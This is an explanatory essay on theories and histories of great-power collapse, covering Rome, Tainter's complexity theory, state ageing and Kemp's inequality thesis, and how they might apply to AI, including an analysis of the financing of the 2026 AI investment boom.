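# Could AI-driven economic or environmental crises bring down great powers? What theories and histories of collapse suggest

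## What it means for a great power to collapse

A great power is a state that can project military, economic and political force well beyond its own region. Rome, Habsburg Spain, Ming China, the Ottoman Empire, Britain and the Soviet Union were all great powers, and all six lost that position. The usual examples today are the United States and China. Historians and archaeologists have long tried to explain why great powers fall, and their answers depend a good deal on what they count as a fall.

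Artificial intelligence has revived the question, particularly because it may lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some people think AI could bring down a great power through a crash in AI investment that spreads through the financial system, public debt that grows while the tax base shrinks, or mass job loss that ends in revolt. Others worry more about growth that damages the environment and leaves outsiders to suffer the harm, or about a war between rivals who each fear that the other will reach AGI first.

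### Collapse, decline and the end of a state

Collapse is a rapid, large and lasting loss of a society's political and economic organisation. Government offices disappear, trade shrinks and cities empty, and none of these recovers for generations. In decline, a state loses rank or relative power but keeps functioning. State termination is the end of a state as a separate political unit, whether or not its society breaks down. Regime change replaces a state's rulers, or the rules by which they govern, while the state itself survives.

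A single case can fit one of these terms and not another. In the early 1920s Britain governed about a quarter of the world's people, and by the end of the 1960s nearly all of them lived in independent countries. Yet Parliament sat throughout, the Treasury went on collecting taxes, and most British people were far better off in 1970 than in 1920. This was a steep decline. A historian can fairly call it an ending if the unit of analysis is the empire, but not if it is the British state. The Soviet Union's disappearance in December 1991 was a clear state termination. But its fifteen republics already had governments, ministries and borders, and most schools, police forces and factories kept operating in the newly independent states. Whether it was also a collapse depends on how much weight one gives to the deep slump of the 1990s.

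In a review of *Understanding Collapse*, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter (2018) cites these same two empires as cases where the word "collapse" causes confusion. He notes that scholars have applied it to single communities, dynasties, whole civilisations and peoples. His own theory attributes collapse to diminishing returns on added complexity.

Confusion over what counts as collapse matters for anyone drawing lessons from large numbers of cases. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) analysed how long hundreds of premodern states lasted before "termination". According to an account of the research on the website Resilience, that term covers anything from a new ruling elite to a full-scale collapse with the loss of government, written records and population. A change of Chinese dynasty can therefore count as the end of a state even if most officials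 kept their posts. Luke Kemp, one of the researchers on that study, defines societal collapse more strictly in his book *Goliath's Curse*. In the definition quoted in Peace Magazine's review, several systems of power fragment, and hierarchy, population density and energy capture all fall.

Most crises stop well short of collapse. The study *Navigating polycrisis* scored 169 past crises on thirteen possible outcomes, including uprisings, assassinations, civil war and fragmentation. Some societies suffered many of these at once. In a few cases, the surviving sources record none.

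### Triggers and vulnerabilities

A trigger is the event that immediately precedes a collapse, such as an invasion, a drought or a default. A vulnerability is an existing weakness that lets a trigger do lasting damage.

The geographer Karl Butzer, in *Collapse, environment, and society* (2012), applies the distinction to Old Kingdom Egypt, the state that built the great pyramids. Over 160 years or more, the pharaohs granted much of the best farmland to funerary temples, which took it off the tax rolls, while the treasury went on paying the priests. Provincial governors made their posts hereditary. Then the Akkadians destroyed Byblos, the port that supplied Egypt's timber, wine and olive oil, and the crown lost its income from that trade. Pepi II died around 2184 BCE after an improbably long reign. About twenty powerless kings followed him in roughly twenty years, and the country split among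 provincial strongmen. Low Nile floods probably brought famine at about the same time, though Butzer concedes that the dates are too rough to prove a link. If Egypt had had a full treasury and obedient governors, the same floods might have caused only a few years of hunger.

Explanations of collapse nonetheless rely heavily on triggers. Tainter counted 43 explanations in Guy Middleton's survey of sixteen ancient cases, and 25 of them blamed climate, invaders or natural catastrophe. He suspects that scholars raised on a belief in progress prefer to see collapse as bad luck. Triggers may also get more attention because a burnt palace or a dry lake bed is easier to find and date than evidence of an empty treasury. The archaeologist Timothy Kohler, another of the researchers on the state-lifespan study, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023)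 that droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers", and that a society's internal dynamics determine whether they lead to collapse. Andrew Lawler's *Collapse?* reports that Colin Renfrew and other archaeologists go further, holding that complex societies are remarkably well insulated against any single failure.

In hindsight, historians can find a vulnerability in any state that collapsed, because every state has debts, feuds or unhappy provinces. Vulnerability therefore helps explain a collapse only when two states faced a similar shock and only one of them survived.

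Six former great powers compare as follows, with starting dates that a historian could move by decades:

| Great power | How long the end took | Trigger | What survived | Kind of ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western Rome | About a century, 376–476 | Migrations under pressure from the Huns, amid civil wars | The Church, Latin, much of Roman law; the eastern empire | State termination and, on most material measures, collapse |
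| Habsburg Spain | About 70 years, from the revolts of 1640 to the peace of 1713–14 | Death of the childless Charles II in 1700 and a war over the succession | The Spanish monarchy, under a new dynasty, and its American colonies | Decline, then a change of dynasty |
| Ming China | Under 20 years, from the rebellions of the late 1620s to 1644; loyalists held out in the south until 1662 | Rebel capture of Beijing, then Manchu conquest | The bureaucracy, the examination system, most of the territory | State termination |
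| Ottoman Empire | Two centuries of lost territory, then a final decade, 1912–22 | Defeat in the First World War | An officer corps and civil service that went on to run the Turkish Republic | Decline, then state termination |
| British Empire | About 50 years, 1947–97, with most of it over by the late 1960s | The cost of the Second World War, and independence movements | The British state, entire | Decline |
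| Soviet Union | About two years, 1989–91 | The failed coup of August 1991 | Fifteen republics; Russia kept the seat on the UN Security Council | State termination |

Only Western Rome comes close to collapse in the strict sense, and historians disagree even about that case. The fall of the Ming killed enormous numbers of people, but the Manchu Qing dynasty had resumed civil-service examinations by 1646.

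### How Western Rome came apart

By the late fourth century the Roman Empire usually had two emperors, one in the east and one in the west, and the division became permanent in 395. The west had less revenue, a smaller army and a thinner administration. In 376 Goths fleeing the Huns, nomads from the steppe, sought refuge in the eastern empire. They revolted after Roman officials mistreated them, and in 378 they defeated an imperial army at Adrianople, now in European Turkey.

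The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, dates the start of the fall of the west to that battle and describes what followed as a state breaking up from within. Emperors and generals recruited Gothic and other "barbarian" armies to fight one another, and the leaders of those armies wanted a place in the empire. Alaric, whose troops sacked Rome in 410, held a Roman command and wanted supplies and recognition from the emperor Honorius. In 454 the emperor Valentinian III assassinated Aetius, the general who had stopped Attila the Hun, and Aetius's supporters soon killed Valentinian. By the time the commander Odoacer deposed the boy emperor Romulus Augustulus in 476, little of the western empire was left to take over.

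Peter Heather, a historian of the late empire, mainly blames outsiders for Rome's fall. History News Network's *Why Did Rome Fall?* argues that they deprived the western empire of the taxes it needed to pay its armies. The Huns drove two waves of people into the empire, in 376–80 and 405–8, too close together for Rome to deal with each group in turn. The newcomers merged into the Visigoths in Gaul and the Vandals in North Africa, with tens of thousands of warriors between them. They broke the western armies, then seized or ravaged the provinces whose taxes would have paid for new armies. Local landowners could not move their estates, so they came to terms with whoever now held the district. Each lost province left Rome with fewer soldiers to defend the rest. The worst loss was Africa, which fell to the Vandals in 439. It was the richest province the west still had, and its grain fed the city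 of Rome, as David Porreca notes in *Resource Depletion, Despotism and the End of Empires*.

Heather's best evidence is that the eastern half of the Roman Empire had the same institutions as the western half but lasted for centuries longer. If those institutions had been fatal in themselves, both halves should have fallen. But the halves were not equally strong when the shock came, and Heather's own account describes an empire that was already vulnerable. Defending against a revived Persia had taken up Roman money and soldiers since the third century. Heather argues that before then, the empire had enough spare capacity to destroy invading groups before they could combine. Without that capacity, the same invaders became a mortal danger.

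The two historians also disagree about the economy. Heather holds that farming across most of the empire peaked in the fourth century, just before the fall, which would rule out economic decay as a cause. Devereaux cites counts of rural sites that drop in the west from the late third or fourth century on, often by half or more. North Africa is an exception, and in Syria the counts rise. Archaeologists miss some later settlements because villagers built in wood and used less pottery, but the western provinces still look less healthy just before the fall than Heather suggests.

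### Ruin or transformation

Until the 1970s most historians followed Edward Gibbon's eighteenth-century *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* in treating the end of the western Roman Empire as a catastrophe. Peter Brown changed that with *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) and later books, which describe a long transformation in which Roman, Christian and Germanic ways of life fused. Much evidence supports this view. Visigoths and Franks were minorities in the kingdoms they ruled, and most of their subjects were still Roman provincials. The new kings copied Roman court ceremony and kept parts of Roman law and administration. The Church survived and grew after the state that had sponsored it was gone.

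The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins thinks this picture leaves out how people lived. In *The Fall of Rome*, an exchange for Oxford University Press, he and Heather agree that the effects were huge. Ward-Perkins argues that Rome had spread comfort well beyond a tiny elite, and that its fall brought a return to "prehistoric" levels of material comfort. A pottery works at La Graufesenque in southern France had sold tableware from Scotland to Libya, and ordinary households bought some of it. In Britain such goods almost disappeared within about two generations. A survey outside Rome found that the number of settlements fell by three quarters. The average cow shrank from about 120 centimetres high in Roman times to 112 in the early Middle Ages, smaller than before the Romans came.

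Cities, armies and populations shrank too. Devereaux estimates that the city of Rome had a million people at its height and 80,000 afterwards. Arles shrank until its inhabitants lived inside the old amphitheatre and used its outer wall for defence. Constantine had about 400,000 professional soldiers, while a major army of the Frankish kings had 10,000 to 20,000 men, mostly amateurs. The historian Bruce Frier estimates that Gaul and Germany did not regain their second-century population until about 1200, and Italy until about 1250.

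Brown argues that historians have overrated what came before. Brown infers from the poverty of the sixth century that the Roman west was never very rich, and that "there had never been a commercial unity to be destroyed". The dispute over the fall is therefore partly about the Roman economy at its height, and later evidence on that counts against Brown's view. The clearest test comes from shipwrecks. Known wrecks become rarer from the second century, but merchants were then switching from clay jars, which last on the seabed, to barrels, which rot and leave wrecks harder to find. Wrecks with cargoes of stone avoid that problem. Their number holds steady until about 400 and then drops, as one would expect if a large sea trade had depended on the empire's peace.

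Human bones are harder to interpret. An early study by the economic historian Willem Jongman found that thigh bones, a guide to height and so to childhood health, shortened sharply in the fifth century. In 2019 Jongman and two colleagues published a larger dataset with the opposite pattern, in which people grew shorter as the empire filled up and taller as it emptied. Kemp draws on findings like these, and according to The Tyee (2025), *Goliath's Curse* says that people ate better and grew taller after the west fell. The claim about height has support, but the claim about diet is doubtful, because finds of animal bone, the best guide to how much meat people ate, drop steeply in Italy between 450 and 650. Jongman's team attributed the Romans' shorter height to disease, which spread through crowded cities and along busy trade routes. Devereaux suspects that the sample is skewed, since rich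 Romans often chose cremation and so left no skeletons to measure.

A society can lose its organisation even if some of its members benefit, as peasants who no longer faced a tax collector may have. Ward-Perkins has a much stronger case than Brown on trade, cities, armies and buildings, while Brown has a much stronger case on language, religion and law.

Archaeologists have extended the argument beyond Rome. Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, who edited *Questioning Collapse* (2010), object to stories in which a whole people vanishes along with its monuments. The Maya are the standard example. Many of their large lowland cities emptied in the ninth and tenth centuries, yet millions of people speak Mayan languages today. In *Understanding Collapse*, Middleton likewise criticizes misleading myths that overlook resilience. By the time of Middleton's later survey, *Collapse Studies in Archaeology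 from 2012 to 2023* (2024), apocalyptic stories had lost much of their standing among specialists. Tainter replies that *Understanding Collapse* never defines collapse, so readers cannot tell which of its sixteen cases belong there. Two of them, the Moche of Peru and Angkor in Cambodia, seem not to have been collapses even on Middleton's account. Ward-Perkins worries instead that habitually calling every upheaval a transformation makes people forget how badly things have gone wrong before.

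Better dating can settle some disputes about collapse. In *The center cannot hold*, Marsh, Vranich and colleagues (2023) combined 102 radiocarbon dates from Tiwanaku, a city in the Bolivian Andes. Its people stopped building monuments around 720. Permanent residents were gone by about 1010, and the last temporary camps by about 1050. The team estimates that the final breakdown took about twenty years, though it could have taken anywhere from almost no time to seventy years. The drought that many scholars had blamed appears to have begun in the twelfth century, too late to have caused the collapse. The city collapsed quickly, but a few communities elsewhere kept up some of its traditions.

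## Why states grow fragile: complexity, age and inequality

Old Kingdom Egypt lacked reserves when the Nile ran low, and scholars have proposed several general explanations of why states lose them. Tainter blames the growing resources needed to sustain complexity. Scheffer and colleagues found that premodern states became more likely to end as they aged, for reasons that are still uncertain. Kemp mainly blames inequality.

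### Complexity and its falling returns

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter argued that societies become more complex, adding specialised roles, institutions and layers of control, to solve problems. A kingdom short of water appoints canal inspectors. One with hostile neighbours raises a standing army, then hires tax collectors to fund it and auditors to check the tax collectors. Supporting these roles ultimately takes food or fuel, because people who do not farm still have to be fed.

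Early additions to a state's complexity bring large benefits, because rulers tend to start with the easy problems and the cheap remedies. Later additions cost as much and achieve less. Population growth and higher living standards soon use up the early gains, but the state must still fund the new offices every year. Eventually the society spends most of its surplus on keeping itself running and can no longer absorb a shock it would once have survived.

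Suppose a river kingdom pays each canal inspector 20 cartloads of grain a year. The first inspector raises the harvest by 100 cartloads, and the next six add 60, 40, 20, 10, 6 and 4. In a drought their work yields half as much, but they still need as much grain to live on.

| Inspectors | Extra harvest | Pay | Surplus in a normal year | Surplus in a drought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 30 |
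| 3 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 40 |
| 5 | 230 | 100 | 130 | 15 |
| 7 | 240 | 140 | 100 | −20 |

In an ordinary year, the kingdom looks healthy with seven inspectors and has a larger surplus than it had with one. But a drought puts it in deficit. If Tainter is right, the kingdom usually responds by appointing an eighth inspector.

Rome is Tainter's best-known case. Conquest paid for itself at first, and after Rome seized the Macedonian treasury in 167 BCE, it stopped taxing its citizens' property. Later, the remaining neighbours were either too poor to be worth conquering or too strong to conquer. The empire then had to fund its army mainly from agricultural revenue. Third-century emperors took most of the silver out of the coinage, and Diocletian and his successors enlarged both the army and the bureaucracy.

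The theory is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of complexity, let alone of its return. Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, cite the growth of US administrative regulations by about 2,500 pages a year between 1950 and 2000, but they concede that evidence on how complexity changes over time is scarce. Page counts also measure only the burden of regulation and leave out benefits such as keeping lead out of petrol.

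Schunck and colleagues turned the theory into a simulation. Their society has 400 members, each with links to about eight others, and all of them start as labourers. At each step a random shock, usually small and occasionally severe, cuts the resource that they harvest. If output per head falls below what the society needs, it promotes a well-connected labourer to administrator. Administrators produce nothing, but every labourer with a link to one joins a more productive group. Total output is

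E = R(L^0.75 + 1.05 × C^0.75)

where R is the resource left after the shock, L is the number of labourers without a link to an administrator and C is the number with one.

The first administrators have the most links, so output rises. Later ones mostly supervise people who already have a supervisor, which adds no output, and each promotion removes a worker. Once output starts to fall, even small shocks leave the society short, so it promotes more people and output falls further. In a typical run, everyone ends up as an administrator and production stops.

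Much of this follows from the model's design. Administrators can never go back to labouring, and Schunck and colleagues acknowledge that this builds collapse into the model. The society also starts with no surplus, since its output in an undisturbed year exactly equals its needs. The early boom is partly a result of how the model calculates output. Each group's output rises less than proportionally with its size, so splitting the workforce into two equal halves raises total output by 19 per cent before any bonus for supervision.

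The conditions that prevent collapse are more informative. When Schunck and colleagues let members switch roles at random, at an average rate of at least one per step, the society usually survived. But in one run, slightly over half its members were administrators and it produced only about half of what it needed. Higher productivity among supervised workers lengthened survival the most. In an earlier simulation by other researchers, which Schunck and colleagues discuss, complex societies were less likely to collapse. That simulation tied the size of the warrior class to the food supply, so the elite could not grow larger than the farmers could feed.

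Much therefore depends on whether a state can cut its overheads when its income drops. Tainter argues that societies seldom simplify themselves on purpose. But some have, and the Byzantine Empire outlived the western empire by so long partly because it could reform and decentralise.

Applying a theory from 1988 to AI takes some inference. If AI let one official do the work of four, each inspector's work in the example would take 5 cartloads instead of 20. In a drought, the kingdom with seven inspectors would then have a surplus of 85 cartloads instead of a deficit of 20. Cheaper research would also help by making new remedies less expensive to find. In the network model, these gains would resemble a rise in productivity, which often only delayed collapse if the society kept adding administrators.

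But if writing a rule and checking compliance cost almost nothing, governments may write many more rules, and firms may use AI to dispute and evade them, until both sides spend as much as before. AI also has its own running costs, for chips, electricity and specialists. And if a kingdom has dismissed its inspectors and forgotten how to train new ones, it loses the entire extra harvest when its AI system fails, which in a drought means 120 cartloads. A government should become more resilient if it uses AI to remove layers of control, but less resilient if it keeps every old layer and adds AI on top.

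### Whether states age

Scheffer and colleagues looked for vulnerability in 324 premodern states without first assuming a cause. They used survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that medical researchers use to study deaths and engineers use to study breakdowns.

The study covers 324 states, but Wismayer, in *Humanity's Endgame*, puts the dataset at 300, and some descriptions of Kemp's book mention more than 400 societies. The higher figures probably come from a longer list described in Kemp (2024), *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, which includes over 440 states and runs from 3100 BCE to 2021, whereas the study stops at 1800 CE.

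Survival analysis centres on the hazard rate, the chance that something that has reached a given age will end within the next year. If 200 states reach the age of fifty and one of them ends before fifty-one, the hazard rate at fifty is half a per cent. In people, the rate doubles about every six or seven years. For wine glasses in a restaurant, it hardly changes with age, because people are as likely to drop a new glass as an old one. If states also had a steady hazard, of half a per cent a year, the share surviving to age t would be e^(−0.005t). About 61 per cent would survive for 100 years and 37 per cent for 200, and a state of any age would last another 200 years on average. An earlier study of 42 ancient empires found a steady hazard.

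Scheffer and colleagues found instead that the hazard rate rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, so a few states could last far longer than usual. The BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), an article by members of the team, reports a similar pattern in a second database, Seshat, which covers 291 states and other polities. The pattern also held when the researchers left out dynasties, which often end in a succession dispute. Curry (2024), in *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, quotes the paper's conclusion that new states have "some benefit of youth". Very large states seem to have had shorter lives. Kemp estimates that the biggest empires lasted 155 years on average.

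Researchers can still only guess at what wears states down over two centuries. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, increasing complexity, growing inequality and extractive institutions, which take wealth from most people to benefit a few. The BBC article adds conflict within the elite, and disease and violence in crowded cities. A simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, based on structural-demographic theory, produces a similar timescale. Its simulated agrarian states break down after about 200 years because a growing population has filled the available elite positions.

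Archaeologists have some direct evidence that societies can lose resilience before they fall. Populations of the first farmers in Europe and of Pueblo maize farmers in the American Southwest recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts shortly before their collapses. The Pueblo crises came around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 CE, roughly two centuries apart on average. This evidence fits the ageing hypothesis, but it comes from only two groups, and neither had states like those in the study.

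The statistical case that states grow fragile with age depends on a shortage of short-lived states. If the risk of collapse stayed the same as states aged, the shortest lifespans should be the most common, but lifespans in both databases cluster around 200 years. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that researchers may have missed short-lived states. Such states leave few ruins, and historians may class them as uprisings or interludes, as with England's eleven-year Commonwealth. Seshat mostly samples the past at hundred-year intervals, so it can miss a state that began and ended between two samples.

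Wand combined a steady hazard with a chance of discovery that grows with a state's lifespan. Suppose the hazard is half a per cent a year, and a state has a 10 per cent chance of entering the record if it lasts ten years, 63 per cent if it lasts a century and 95 per cent if it lasts three centuries. Recorded lifespans then peak at about 110 years, even though no state grows more fragile with age. Wand found that a model of this form fitted the MOROS data practically as well as the ageing model did, but that the ageing model fitted the Seshat data modestly better.

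China should provide a check, because its court historians recorded even brief dynasties. Kemp mentions an earlier study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, which implies that a dynasty becomes less likely to fall the longer it lasts. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting collapse, attributes the same claim about human projects in general to the writer Nassim Taleb. But Scheffer's team found that the risk rose with age among Chinese dynasties too, and 22 cases are too few to settle the matter. Kemp also left the Maya, Minoan Crete, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui out of MOROS because their statehood or dates were too uncertain, so the result does not cover several of the most famous collapses.

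Even if premodern states did age, industrial ones may not. Premodern states relied for revenue on harvests that grew slowly if at all, and many depended on one family producing a competent heir. Industrial economies grow, and elections can replace rulers without endangering the state. Foreign governments and lenders also tend to prop up a state that fails, often because they can profit from it. According to Peace Magazine, Kemp counts 202 states in 1816, of which fifty have since disappeared, 35 of them violently. That is a quarter in about two centuries, while roughly half of premodern states ended within 200 years. The comparison is loose because the premodern list counts some changes of dynasty as endings.

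Being young may even be a disadvantage for a modern state. *Cliophysics*, a study of how long African polities last, found that the risk of political change was U-shaped in some countries. It was high in the first years, fell for a while, and rose again as the government lost legitimacy.

The ageing result implies little about AI directly. Counted from 1789, the United States is 237 years old and its risk would have levelled off, while the risk for the People's Republic of China, founded in 1949, would still be rising. One could also count China's age from 221 BCE. A process that takes two centuries is a poor guide to a technology that changes every few months, but the list of causes might still apply. If AI made wealth much more concentrated within a decade, a young state could acquire the weaknesses of an old one. AI might also help a state renew itself. Tim Lenton, another member of the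 team, notes in Washington State University's account that the societies which came through crises and lived much longer "had to reinvent themselves".

### Inequality and extraction

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp calls a society built on domination a Goliath, after the biblical giant who looked invincible but fell to a single stone. Kemp argues that Goliaths grow where rulers can loot resources, a few people can monopolise weapons, and the land is hard to leave. Grain is the classic lootable resource because a tax collector can see, seize and store it.

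Jehn (2025) summarises how such a society weakens in *The people's history of collapse*. The elite uses its control of force and resources to take more from everyone else. The rich buy influence over the state, which then protects their wealth, and debt gives them a further hold over the poor. Corruption spreads, and members of the elite fight over the top positions. Extraction also yields less over time, because rulers take the richest land and the easiest conquests first. Ordinary people are left with few reserves and little reason to defend the state, so a drought or an invasion can bring it down. In a talk reported in Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse*, Kemp called this process "popular evisceration" and compared it to today's cost-of-living crisis.

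One of Kemp's examples is Çatalhöyük, a settlement founded about 9,000 years ago in what is now Turkey. For around a thousand years its houses were similar in size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then some houses grew larger than others. Economists estimate that the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, doubled in three centuries. Within a few more centuries the settlement was empty. According to Wismayer, Kemp sees similar signs of rising inequality before almost every decline or collapse he examined.

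*Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models mathematically one way that inequality could make a state fall suddenly. Factions put their resources into a common pool, which the state shares out according to political power. Factions that receive more gain more power, so inequality grows for as long as everyone cooperates. A faction can also rebel, which loses it resources now but improves its political standing. While most factions benefit from the pool, a single rebel is harmless. After a long period of growing inequality, many factions are close to the point where they would gain more by rebelling than by cooperating. If one then rebels, the pool shrinks, which leads others to rebel and shrinks it further.

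In this model, a state is least stable when its leading faction is strongest. Alexander the Great's empire fits this pattern, since it was at its largest when he died in 323 BCE and then broke up. But Lawson and Oak assumed from the start that cooperation increases inequality. They also admit that their historical examples are selective, and they did not fit the model to data.

The sociologist Stephen Riggins, in his review for Peace Magazine, thinks Kemp exaggerates the harm done by inequality. He adds that Kemp contradicts himself on whether the modern world is just a more intense version of the past, and that past collapses may be a poor guide to future ones.

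Another problem with blaming inequality is that many unequal states did not fall. The Roman Empire was very unequal for centuries before the west broke up, and the eastern half, which survived, had its own great landowners and slaves. Britain became the world's leading power while, by Kemp's account, the lives of ordinary English people were getting shorter. Extraction can even protect a state. Jehn reports that Chinese emperors who extracted less kept their thrones longer, but also that a state that extracts less can afford fewer soldiers and may fall to a neighbour that extracts more.

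Research on how different societies cope with disasters gives Kemp better support. Jehn cites studies by the anthropologist Peter Peregrine, who found that societies with broader political participation tended to adapt better to climate shocks and epidemics. But these studies are about who makes decisions, and only indirectly about how wealth is distributed.

Kemp and Tainter agree that returns fall as a state expands, but Tainter blames complexity for making states fragile, while Kemp blames inequality. A complex society with little inequality would distinguish between the two theories, since Tainter should expect it to be fragile and Kemp should expect it to be resilient. There were few such societies in premodern history, because nearly all complex states were very unequal. The Nordic countries would be a better test, but they have been both complex and fairly equal for less than a century.

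At Stanford in April 2026, Kemp argued that, without stronger checks, technologies such as AI are more likely to accelerate problems than to solve them. He proposed that juries of citizens, briefed by experts, should have a say in decisions that private companies now make. According to Wismayer, Kemp extends his theory to the present by arguing that data has joined fossil fuels as a lootable resource, that autonomous drones are weapons a few can monopolise, and that mass surveillance has made it harder to free people from their rulers' control. Kemp calls one possible future the "Silicon Goliath", in which advanced algorithms crush democracy and freedom.

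The comparison between data and grain is imperfect, because a company can copy someone's data without depriving them of it. AI chips and data centres are a closer match, because they are expensive, easy to find and owned by only a few.

AI might also break the link between inequality and collapse. In Kemp's theory, extraction weakens rulers because they depend on the people they exploit, who can leave, rebel or refuse to fight. Rulers who could use AI to do the work, watch the population and operate the weapons would depend less on those people. Such a state could be very unequal and still durable, which is one way to understand the Silicon Goliath. Kemp's theory would then better explain how AI could entrench a great power's rulers than how it could bring the state down.

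Lawson and Oak's model gives some reason to doubt that surveillance would make a state safe. They varied the cost of rebellion across the model's full range, and the cycle of collapse remained. The factions that bring down a state may also be rich and well armed, and surveillance that frightens farmers may do little to restrain the generals and ministers who run it.

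## A crash in AI investment and its reach

Complexity and inequality usually take generations to weaken a state, but a financial crash can do serious damage within months. In November 2026 the Nasdaq, an American stock index weighted towards technology companies, fell 10 per cent in its worst week since 2020. Its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). Turmoil over the leadership of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, caused part of the fall, and investors were buying again by the following Monday.

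A fall in share prices can bring down a great power only if several things go wrong in turn. AI companies spend far more than they earn and borrow to cover the gap. Investors then lose confidence, so shares and bonds lose value. Households that own shares spend less, lenders with losses lend less, and companies stop building data centres, all at about the same time. Finally, the resulting recession has to do lasting damage to the state's politics or its standing abroad. The early steps are easy to document, but few crashes have led to the last one.

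### Spending ahead of revenue

The investment strategist David Roche estimates in *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) that investment in American AI since 2013 exceeds $3.1 trillion, including money companies have promised but not yet spent. *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), cites the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast that the United States will spend over $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6 per cent of national output a year.

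Most of the spending comes from the hyperscalers, large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. For years they paid for data centres out of profits. But the European Central Bank (ECB) found that in 2026 most American hyperscalers spent more cash than they generated, as Croucher reports, and they are filling the gap with debt. The ECB estimates that they have more than $4 trillion in obligations that do not appear on their balance sheets, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*.

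Roche's estimate from September is lower. He counts $356 billion of long-term debt and $248 billion of leases on the balance sheets of hyperscalers and AI labs. Another $2.4 trillion or so of leases and purchase commitments is off their balance sheets. On these figures, only a fifth of what the companies owe or have promised appears on their balance sheets. A promise to buy chips is less dangerous than a loan, because a company may be able to delay or renegotiate it. But the supplier then loses expected revenue, which it may have borrowed against.

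AI companies have also invested heavily in one another. Suppose a chipmaker puts $10 billion into an AI lab, and the lab promises to buy $15 billion of chips. The chipmaker can now forecast higher sales, which raises its share price, and the lab can show lenders that it has a rich backer. If the lab fails to find enough customers, the chipmaker loses the sales and the value of its stake at the same time.

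The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 such deals made since 2023. The investors lent about $650 billion and bought about $300 billion of equity, so more than two thirds of the money was debt. In return, they received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, 2026). The ECB warns in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing of this kind makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

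### What could end the boom

*European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a blog post in which ECB economists consider two explanations for high AI share prices. Investors may be rationally paying for a chance of enormous gains, since the most they can lose is their stake. Or they may be overconfident, in which case the eventual losses would be larger and faster. The economists conclude that both explanations imply a boom followed by a correction, but neither explanation shows when the correction would come.

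AI could also succeed as a technology and still ruin its investors. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) warned that stronger competition could push down profits and set off an abrupt correction even if AI made the economy more productive. Roche thinks this is already a danger, because using a Chinese model often costs only 10 to 20 per cent as much as using an American one. He argues that most firms will not pay ten times more for slightly better quality.

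Politics can also shake investors' confidence. On 5 November, after the Democrats did well in the midterm elections, investors feared tighter scrutiny of AI and delays to data centres. The Nasdaq fell 5.5 per cent that day, and the hundred large companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost $2.5 trillion in market value, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

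### Ferguson's revenue arithmetic

In a June working paper (Ferguson, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*), the historian Niall Ferguson roughly estimates how much AI would have to earn to justify this investment. He assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. At the top of that range, a 10 per cent return requires $900 billion of profit a year after energy costs and depreciation, the yearly loss of value as equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. Ferguson says this implies $2.7 trillion of annual revenue, which assumes that a third of revenue is profit.

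The answer depends a good deal on the assumptions. The middle row below uses $5.5 trillion. Croucher gives this as the total that America's biggest technology companies could spend by 2030, according to forecasts cited by the ECB.

| Total investment | Yearly profit for a 10% return | Revenue if a third is profit | Revenue if half is profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4 trillion | $400 billion | $1.2 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
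| $5.5 trillion | $550 billion | $1.65 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| $9 trillion | $900 billion | $2.7 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

Ferguson calls $2.7 trillion "to say the least, ambitious". The four companies he discusses took in about $1.5 trillion from all their businesses in their 2025 financial years, including Amazon's shops and Google's advertising. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2024. To reach $2.7 trillion, its revenue would have to grow about 200-fold, which would take until 2030 if it tripled every year, or until 2033 if it doubled. OpenAI is only one seller, so the whole industry would need to grow by a smaller multiple. But very few companies have kept tripling their revenue once it reached tens of billions of dollars.

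Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, is mostly other companies' spending on AI. It shows that those companies still believe in the boom, but it is little evidence of whether their own customers will pay enough. Sales of AI services are a more direct measure of that demand, but they leave out some of the benefit. If AI helps Google sell more advertising or Amazon run its warehouses with less waste, the investment earns a return without anyone buying an AI product.

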